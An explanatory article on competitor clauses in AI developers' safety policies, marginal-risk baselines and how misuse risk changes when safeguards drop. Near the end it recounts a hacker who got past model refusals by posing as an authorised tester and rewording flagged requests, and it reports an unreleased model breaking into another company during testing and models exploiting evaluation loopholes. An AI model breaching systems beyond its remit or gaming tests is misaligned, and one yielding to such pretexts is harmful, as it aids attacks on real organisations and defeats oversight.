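# Safety parity: AI developers that tie their safety standards to the least safe competitor

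## What a promise to match the least safe competitor means

Safety parity means matching one's level of safety to that of the least safe relevant competitor. The idea comes up in artificial intelligence because a few companies build the most capable models, compete hard, and largely decide for themselves how much to safeguard them. No leading developer has promised safety parity outright, but several have adopted a weaker commitment called a competitor clause, a passage in a developer's safety policy that makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least six companies whose policies referred, openly or by implication, to risk measured against competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened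 or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions that depend on competitors.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. Without safeguards, either model could give a person with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. The careful developer has trained its model to refuse such requests, filters conversations, checks who may use the model for advanced biology, and protects the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) against theft. The lax developer has little more than a model that refuses at first, and a patient user can persuade it to answer within an afternoon. The careful developer's safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists. Someone there asks whether the company may drop them, since a terrorist can use the other model.

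The premise is realistic enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Two equally capable models are also not necessarily equally dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a model to build such a weapon depends on which safeguards its developer uses and how the developer tests them.

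### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

The careful developer would look for its answer in its safety framework, its published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that helped introduce the idea, lists twelve companies with such a policy in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

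Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" is a set of safeguards, which are measures that reduce a model's risk. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For that threshold, Anthropic lists filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls against theft. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a further test of whether the risk remaining after the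 safeguards are in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

A capability threshold is only a stand-in for risk. AI frameworks mostly name a capability and infer the danger from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older industries, which state how likely a given harm may be. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. Older industries also separate inherent risk, which exists before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains after them. In the opening case, the two models cross the same threshold and have the same inherent risk, but their residual risk differs. The careful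 developer wants to know whether it may let its own residual risk rise.

### Risk compared with what

Absolute risk is the total risk that a model or a group of models poses. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline world

Developers have a decent reason to prefer estimates of marginal risk to estimates of absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both quantities are uncertain. However, marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result before anyone has tested anything.

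Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline in use: human performance without the model, the state of the world at some earlier date (often 2023), the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1.0 in a thousand in a world without AI, 1.1 with the models of 2023, and 1.2 with the careful developer's previous model, which was weaker and had safeguards. One unguarded model of today's ability raises the chance to 5.0. A second raises it only to 5.2, because most would-be attackers need just one. The careful developer now calculates the marginal risk of offering its new model without safeguards.

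| Baseline | Risk in the baseline world (per thousand) | Risk with the unguarded model added | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| The models of 2023 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| The developer's last model | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| The lax rival's model | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Dropping the safeguards looks indefensible on three of these baselines and nearly harmless on the last, the competitor baseline, even though the model is the same in every row. The argument for dropping them rests on that 0.2, which is made up here and which a real developer would find very hard to establish.

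The competitor baseline can also hide how much risk developers create together. Once both models are unguarded, each developer can subtract the other's risk and report a marginal risk of 0.2. Together they have raised the danger by 4.2 over a world without AI, yet the marginal risks they report add up to only 0.4. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains more generally that when the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A developer that always compares a new model with its own last one can have a similar problem, since many small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

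A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it ignores threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it could put a developer at a disadvantage if rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Comparing a model with what already exists can also be reasonable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone may download, says that a model adds little risk at the moment of release if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that this does not determine how much harm the release could cause downstream.

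Developers do not agree on a baseline even for biology. In the policies that METR surveyed, OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice more than the tools of 2021 would, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. Developers use these fixed baselines to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. They can still use a competitor as the baseline when they decide how strong those safeguards must be.

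When other industries compare new systems with existing ones, they usually choose good ones. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues remark that it would be hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

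### The promise and its two readings

The pure promise takes the competitor baseline as far as it will go. For one kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons, give each relevant rival a score r for the strength of its safeguards. The developer then sets its own score, s, by the rule

s = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If three rivals score 9, 6 and 2 on safety, the developer must score 2. That requirement stays the same if the rival at 9 improves to 10, but rises to 5 if the rival at 2 improves to 5. The rule can therefore raise the developer's standard, but only when the least safe rival improves. A new competitor with no safeguards would lower the required score to zero.

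A competitor should count as "relevant" only if its model has crossed the same capability threshold. A model that knows little biology needs no biological safeguards, and if such a model counted, its lack of safeguards would set the standard for everyone. The scores also have to reflect the protection achieved, because two companies can get different results from the same filter, and a filter that suffices for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

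In ordinary speech the promise is ambiguous, because the equals sign combines two claims that people can make separately. One claim, "at least as safe as the least safe," sets a floor (s ≥ min r) that requires almost nothing. A careful developer could keep all its safeguards or cut them to the lax developer's level and still meet it. The developer would fall below the floor only if it became less safe than every rival. If no developer had any safeguards, they would all meet it.

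By contrast, "only as safe as the least safe" sets a ceiling (s ≤ min r). The careful developer must remove its extra safeguards, even if it can afford them and its customers like them. This would be a bizarre promise to make to the public, which gains nothing from it directly. It makes more sense as a statement to investors that the company will not spend more on safety than the rival that spends least, or as a warning to that rival that cutting corners will give it no advantage.

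The Frontier Model Forum has made the suggestion in the industry's own literature that comes closest to a promise to match the least safe competitor. It suggests that developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. If "baseline" means the weakest safeguards on the market, this is the same promise and requires almost nothing. If it means common practice among serious developers, lax developers would have to improve.

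### Commitments that resemble parity

Most competitor clauses permit, but do not require, a developer to go below its own safety standard when a rival's model is as capable and less protected. Unlike a promise to match the least safe competitor, these clauses start from a standard of the developer's own. Outsiders can hold the developer to that standard until the exception applies, and then they can ask for evidence that it does.

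A developer may instead promise to stay somewhat safer than the worst rival. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would keep its own safeguards "more protective". If the lax developer scores 2, the careful one could fall from 9 to 3 and still keep such a promise. The size of the margin matters far more than its existence, and "more protective" doesn't specify the size. A whole industry could not keep this promise at once, because the company with the weakest safeguards would be breaking it.

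For the lax developer, a promise to match the best rival is the opposite of parity, because it would have to build safeguards as good as the careful developer's. The same promise has little effect on the careful developer in the opening case. Its only rival is the lax one, so it has no better safeguards to copy, and the promise alone would allow it to drop to the lax developer's level. Upward matching, a commitment to adopt a rival's safeguards when they are better than one's own, doesn't require any developer to weaken its safeguards, but it still needs a separate rule to keep existing ones in place. Anthropic has a limited version of this commitment. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to equal it, though it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

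A developer can also promise to be careful if all its competitors are. Anthropic makes such a promise for models able to automate AI research. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, delaying its own work if necessary. In the opening case, a similar promise about biology would never take effect, because the lax developer fails the condition. Unlike the ceiling, it would then require nothing of the careful developer, neither to keep its safeguards nor to drop them. But as with parity, a single careless company is enough to make it ineffective. Anthropic's actual plan for known biological weapons has no such condition, and the company says it expects to maintain or improve those protections whatever its competitors do.

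### What a developer owes and what it will do

On the own-standard view, a developer should not hold its systems to a lower standard merely because other people's systems are riskier. If it is wrong to give a stranger serious help towards a pathogen, it is still wrong when another company's model would have given the same help. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of a biology laboratory so badly secured that it has a one per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that similar risks already being run by other people do not excuse it.

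Safety parity does not directly contradict the own-standard view. That view concerns what a developer owes to the people its model might harm, while parity is a rule for what the developer will do, given what its rivals do. A company could accept that it owes the public strong safeguards and still announce, as a forecast or a threat, that it will lower them if a competitor does. It would then be announcing that in some circumstances it will do what it believes to be wrong. Another company could reject the own-standard view and keep its safeguards anyway because its customers want them. A policy with a competitor clause can establish whether the careful developer has left itself free to drop its protections. Whether dropping them would wrong anyone is a separate question, which the lax developer's conduct does not settle.

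## What developers' safety policies say about competitors

In October 2025, a survey by Williams and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found competitor clauses in the safety frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one by then: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six companies introduced these clauses within six months, between 15 October 2024 and 15 April 2025, although Anthropic's first policy already contained a narrow emergency exception.

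Some of the six are more open about this than others. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly allowed themselves to lower their safeguards and gave a reason. Google DeepMind's clearest permission covers only security against theft. Meta and Microsoft made the comparison part of their test for whether a model is dangerous, and Amazon's framework can be read as making the comparison or not. The remaining seven frameworks belonged to Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab. GovAI wrote "at least", so some of those may contain something similar.

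### Anthropic

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and colleagues recount. Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would itself help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governmental authorities. This was roughly an exception for self-defence, and it would not have covered the careful developer in the opening case, because removing that developer's own filters on biology questions would not stop the lax developer from selling its model.

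The policy of 15 October 2024 went much further. In its opening summary, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But it added an exception later in the document, which it kept in the May 2025 revision. The exception applied if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", the measures its policy set for that threshold, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

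This is a competitor clause in the full sense, and its conditions are loose. It no longer required an emergency or a consultation with government, and it could apply before the rival had released its model or even finished building it. Anthropic also assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small instead of making that a condition. The clause set no lower limit, so if the lax developer scored 2 on safeguards, it did not prevent Anthropic from going down to 2 or below.

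If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level through regulation. The acknowledgment would have made it hard to use the exception quietly. The duty to lobby is weaker protection than it looks, because a government may take years to act or may refuse, and the exception did not require Anthropic to restore its safeguards in the meantime.

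Anthropic did not draw much attention to the change. Its change log describes what the company calls the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings, including how often to test models and which reports to write. None mentions the competitor clause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). Four smaller revisions followed, and the latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy no longer contains the Required Safeguards or the permission to lower them. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now sets out what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't because, it argues, if one company paused alone, the least careful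 developers might set the pace.

How much Anthropic's plan differs from its recommendation for the industry depends on the danger. The two nearly coincide for known biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously. They differ widely for novel biological weapons, which a well-funded team might design with a model in place of scarce human experts. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Meeting the recommendation would probably require safeguards that even a well-staffed group could not reliably get round, and security at about the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

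For models that can automate AI research, the recommendation also covers stopping misuse by the developer's own chief executive and by customers with the backing of a major state. Anthropic's plan for the same models includes comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of the models' tendencies and ambitious research into security. But the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

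The new policy is therefore stricter in one respect and looser in another. Under the 2024 clause, the careful developer in the opening case could have dropped its biology filters once the lax developer's model appeared. Under the current policy it could not, because that part of Anthropic's plan is unconditional. For more dangerous models, the old policy required strong safeguards unless Anthropic could point to a reckless rival. The new one requires the strongest safeguards only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Anthropic acknowledges that developers often know little about each other's safeguards. Under the old policy, that lack of information would have left the strict standard in place, but now it leaves the company with its more modest plan.

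Anthropic's description of its old policy is slightly too generous. In the introduction to the new version, the company says the previous one committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is an accurate summary of the 2024 policy, but the text that Williams and colleagues quote from its last revision explicitly allowed Anthropic to consider what other developers did.

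Competitors can still influence Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model, because the company may justify the decision partly by marginal risk. If it does, it must make extra disclosures, and it needs its board's approval when the argument plays a major role. Later revisions keep these rules. Only version 3.1, of April 2026, bears on competitors. In it, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development even when none of its promises about competitors requires it to.

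### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did not mention competitors' models as a baseline. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, added a clause about them. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

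The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not have safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only under these conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
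- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, in order "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".
- It shares information to show that they are more protective.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is much stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause. OpenAI has to show that the added risk is small, which Anthropic assumed, and it must keep its protections above the rival's level. It can also relax them only in the area of capability where the rival's are weak, so a rival's poorly guarded hacking model would not allow OpenAI to weaken its protections against biological weapons.

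It is nonetheless hard to hold OpenAI to most of these conditions. OpenAI does not explain what rigorous confirmation would involve, and Williams and colleagues found that none of the companies' frameworks describes how to check a competitor's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI also gives no number for what counts as "meaningfully" increasing the risk. In the invented figures used earlier, dropping the safeguards raised the yearly chance of an attack from 5.0 to 5.2 in a thousand. OpenAI could call that negligible because it adds only 4 per cent to the risk that the lax developer has already created, but it would have trouble saying so if the increase were compared with the risk in a world without AI, since it equals a fifth of that risk.

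The public acknowledgement has no deadline, so OpenAI could make it after the change. OpenAI promises to share information only about its claim that it remains safer than the rival, and not about its claim that overall risk has stayed the same, which an outsider would most want to check. OpenAI also only has to remain safer than "the other AI developer", the one whose conduct triggered the clause. If its rivals score 9, 6 and 2 on safety and the lowest-scoring one triggered the clause, OpenAI only has to score above 2.

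A less conspicuous passage of the same framework also concerns competitors. Before OpenAI releases a High model, an internal committee of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this judgement, so it requires no rigorous confirmation, announcement or margin of safety over the rival.

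The passage doesn't specify whether a dangerous rival is a reason for leniency, because OpenAI's model would add little risk, or for caution, because the total risk is already high. If the group takes the lenient view, it can find weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering the requirement or using the marginal risk clause. In either case, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

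Press reports in April 2025 covered the main clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". This comparison shows how large the change was, but it blurs capability with residual risk, because "Critical" in the new framework describes what a model can do before safeguards. The Decoder reported that the clause allowed an adjustment provided that overall risk did not rise. The actual wording is less strict, since OpenAI ruled out only a "meaningful" rise. The Decoder also noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

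The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for safeguards on High models "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would suffice. It also argued that nobody could work out a level of security from the principles OpenAI listed. This vagueness also affects the competitor clause. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a rival, but if outsiders cannot tell how protective its normal standard is, it will be hard for them to tell when OpenAI has lowered that standard or by how much.

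On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework did not repeal the competitor clause, but its own sections on assessing risk and on safety mitigations contain no such clause. Under those sections, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The new framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

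Both documents apply, however. When it released the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. If OpenAI used the clause, it would presumably have to explain how the weaker safeguards still kept risk within the levels set as acceptable in the document it wrote for regulators. This is only a weak constraint, because OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

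The clause may not last much longer. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems under development. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cited preliminary evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, keeps that framework's categories, so the 2025 clause appears to remain in force.

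The part of the clause about Critical models is also no longer hypothetical. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did. In its November card, OpenAI rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity, according to ratings quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The framework calls for halting further development of Critical models until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether it could relax this requirement too if a rival acted recklessly. On a literal reading it could, because the framework lists the halt among the safeguards that the clause lets OpenAI adjust.

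### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has made its safety commitments more dependent on competitors at least once. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In the second version, published on 4 February 2025, the company said that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind had therefore not clearly promised to follow its own protocols if enough other companies lacked comparable ones.

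Google DeepMind removed that sentence on 22 September 2025, in the third version, but kept two narrower passages. In the first, the company observes that certain safeguards have much less "social value" unless the whole industry adopts them, but it draws no explicit conclusion about its own conduct. Under the second, it may adjust its recommended security levels for model weights if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security.

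There is a sensible case for limiting the permission to safeguards against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing Google DeepMind's model if anyone can already get an equally capable one. In the opening case, the careful developer could use such a clause to weaken security for its model weights if the lax developer's were easy to steal, but not to remove its filters or stop checking who uses the model for advanced biology. The European code of practice may draw a similar line. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparisons with open models for security measures, but leaving it unclear whether companies may make them for other safeguards. Still, Google DeepMind's permission has fewer protections than OpenAI's, since it has no stated lower limit and no promise to announce an adjustment.

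### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, and none of the frameworks explicitly permits lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The companies consider competitors earlier, when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Meta's version is the most far-reaching. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. According to the definition quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the opening case, a terrorist could build the weapon with the lax developer's model. Under Meta's test, taken literally, the careful developer's model would therefore not be critical, however capable it is in biology and however few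 safeguards it has.

The test also gives odd results depending on which company comes first. The first company to build a model that can help with such a weapon would cross the threshold, but a second company with an identical model would not if the first model was poorly guarded. If both models are already on the market without safeguards, neither is "unique", because each company can point to the other's. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how literally Meta applies the definition, and that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below the critical threshold. If Meta releases a model with few restrictions, that model could then become the risky competitor's model in another company's assessment.

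Microsoft's framework is less explicit. It describes a "holistic" assessment of whether a model has a dangerous capability and to what level, which includes "the marginal capability uplift" the model offers over tools already available, such as open-weight models. As open-weight models improve, a Microsoft model of fixed ability offers less uplift, so one that would have counted as dangerous in 2025 might not a year later. Microsoft could then conclude that the model did not need a certain safeguard, without anyone deciding to weaken that safeguard.

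Amazon is the weakest of the six cases because its wording is ambiguous. Amazon considers whether a model gives people "material 'uplift'" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, and gives internet search as an example of a tool. If "existing tools" means search engines and the like, Amazon's baseline is more or less fixed and doesn't depend on rivals. If the phrase includes other companies' AI models, Amazon's threshold moves in the same way as Microsoft's. Williams and colleagues say only that it "might include other models".

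GovAI recorded all these wordings in October 2025. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported weakened pause pledges, which suggests that Meta and Google DeepMind may now depend more on what competitors do.

### How close the clauses come to parity

The table lists each passage alongside the kinds of commitment described earlier. Some companies appear more than once, because they changed their policy or because it mentions competitors in more than one place.

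| Company and date | Role of competitors | Kind of commitment | How far safeguards could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor threatens imminent catastrophe | Own standard with an emergency exception | No stated limit, but only after consulting government |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | Permission to go below own standard | No stated limit |
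| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Some of the stronger measures depend on rivals being careful | Own standard, plus a promise to be careful if all competitors are, and limited upward matching | To the company's own plan |
| OpenAI, April 2025, marginal risk clause | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Permission to go below own standard while staying safer than that rival | To just above the rival |
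| OpenAI, April 2025, judgement of safeguards | Rivals' models count towards "baseline risk" | Competitor baseline | As far as OpenAI still finds them sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols may depend on others | Loose promise to be careful if others are | No stated limit |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | Permission to go below own standard, for security only | No stated limit |
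| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's model could enable the same catastrophe | Competitor baseline within the threshold | The threshold might never apply |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Open-weight models offer similar help | Competitor baseline within the threshold | The threshold might never apply |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Existing tools" may include rivals' models | Possibly a competitor baseline | Unclear |

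Anthropic's clause of October 2024, which is no longer in force, came closest to pure parity. A single careless rival was enough to trigger it, and it allowed the company to lower safeguards of every kind to the rival's level. Of the surviving clauses, OpenAI's marginal risk clause is the most explicit, but its margin keeps the company's safeguards above the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause has no such margin and could allow the company to match a rival's level, though only for security. Meta's test could in principle leave a model with fewer safeguards than a rival's, because it requires none once a model falls below the threshold.

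None of these is safety parity, mainly because none requires a company to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. With the careful developer at 9 and the lax one at 2, Anthropic's old clause would have allowed the careful developer to choose any level from 2 to 9, and OpenAI's allows any level above 2.

The difference also shows when the lax developer improves. Once its safeguards are comparable to those OpenAI originally promised, the permission ends and OpenAI has to return to its own standard.

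## Whether lowering safeguards adds risk when a riskier model exists

Anthropic and OpenAI have both justified a competitor clause by arguing that safeguards achieve little once a rival offers an equally dangerous model without them. In the opening case, the careful developer could put the argument like this:

1. The lax developer's model is just as capable, has weaker safeguards and is available to everyone.
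2. Anyone who wants to make a pathogen will use that model.
3. The careful developer's safeguards therefore prevent almost no attacks.
4. Removing them would therefore add almost no risk.

If the first two claims are true, the third follows. The fourth doesn't quite follow, because safeguards also protect against harm that nobody intends.

The argument has some plausibility, and Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes reason this way about research on viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates new risks. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, so a regulator has accepted the existing level of risk, while only the lax developer has accepted the risk from its model.

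The first claim is getting harder to dispute for hacking. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers describe using GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems instead.

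### Three judgements a developer has to make

Before acting on the argument, a developer has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival's safeguards work, and how much total risk would rise if it weakened its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues explain how a developer can misjudge each of these.

A developer that overestimates a rival's model will wrongly conclude that a dangerous substitute for its own model already exists. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections meant for models past one of its thresholds, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed that threshold. To assess a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which may exaggerate the model's performance or come from tests that are not comparable.

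How far one model appears to trail another can depend heavily on the test. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on benchmarks with public data, but 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A developer that looked only at public scores would think its rival was about four months closer than it was.

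Independent testing helps with this. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, "probably" had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. A careful developer could cite that as evidence that the first claim was false for its newest model. However, Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

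A developer can also underestimate the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some protections confidential for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders cannot always detect them by using the model. Companies may also use different methods to get the same protection, so a rival that lacks a familiar filter may be just as well protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

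The judgement about total risk is the hardest. The developer has to decide how large an increase in risk would matter, then work out which safeguards it can weaken, and by how much, without causing an increase that large. This depends on what would-be attackers would do, and nobody has good data on them.

These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because a company under competitive pressure saves time and money if it concludes that the rival's model is powerful, that the rival's safeguards are poor and that its own contribution to the risk is small. Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures or underrate those of competitors. Even an unbiased developer that got each judgement right four times in five, independently of the others, would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Some of its mistakes would leave it with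 unnecessary safeguards, but others would give attackers a second unguarded model.

### Where would-be attackers go

Suppose that 100 people want to make a pathogen. Sixty use the lax developer's model and 40 use the careful developer's. With weak safeguards 5 per cent of them succeed, and with strong safeguards 1 per cent do. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works. While the careful developer keeps its safeguards, the expected number of successes is

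60 × 5% + 40 × 1% = 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4

If it lowers them to the lax developer's level, the number becomes

60 × 5% + 40 × 5% = 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0

That is 1.6 more successful attacks, an increase of almost half, even though the unguarded model was available all along. If all 100 people had already been using the lax developer's model, the expected number would have been 5.0 whether or not the careful developer dropped its safeguards.

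In this simple version, the increase equals the number of attackers who rely on the careful developer's model, multiplied by how much the safeguards reduce their chances of success (40 × 4% = 1.6). Knowing that a riskier model exists is not enough to work out either number. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same: attackers know about the riskier model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models together. The table shows how the example changes when only some of these conditions hold.

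| What attackers do | Successes with the careful developer's safeguards | Successes without them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 use the lax model, 40 use the careful one, and nobody switches | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, but 20 of the 40 switch to the lax model after a refusal | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| All 100 use the lax model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| All 100 use the lax model, but 10 would use both if neither had safeguards, and 8% of those would succeed | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

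Williams and colleagues question the first condition, awareness. A would-be attacker may not know that a model capable of helping already exists, and may instead use a better-known but less capable one. A developer that lowers its safeguards could also make attackers more aware of the capable model. For example, the public acknowledgement that OpenAI's clause requires would point them to it.

Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who, according to an investigation by OALABS Research, broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two well-known models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled, and even edited his CV on the hacked computer he launched the attacks from. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded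 the request less aggressively and carried on.

Uren thinks the same man could now do this just as easily with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. That may be right, but the man chose two of the most famous closed models. His choice is weak evidence about attackers in general, because he is one person and the models refused so rarely that he had little reason to look elsewhere.

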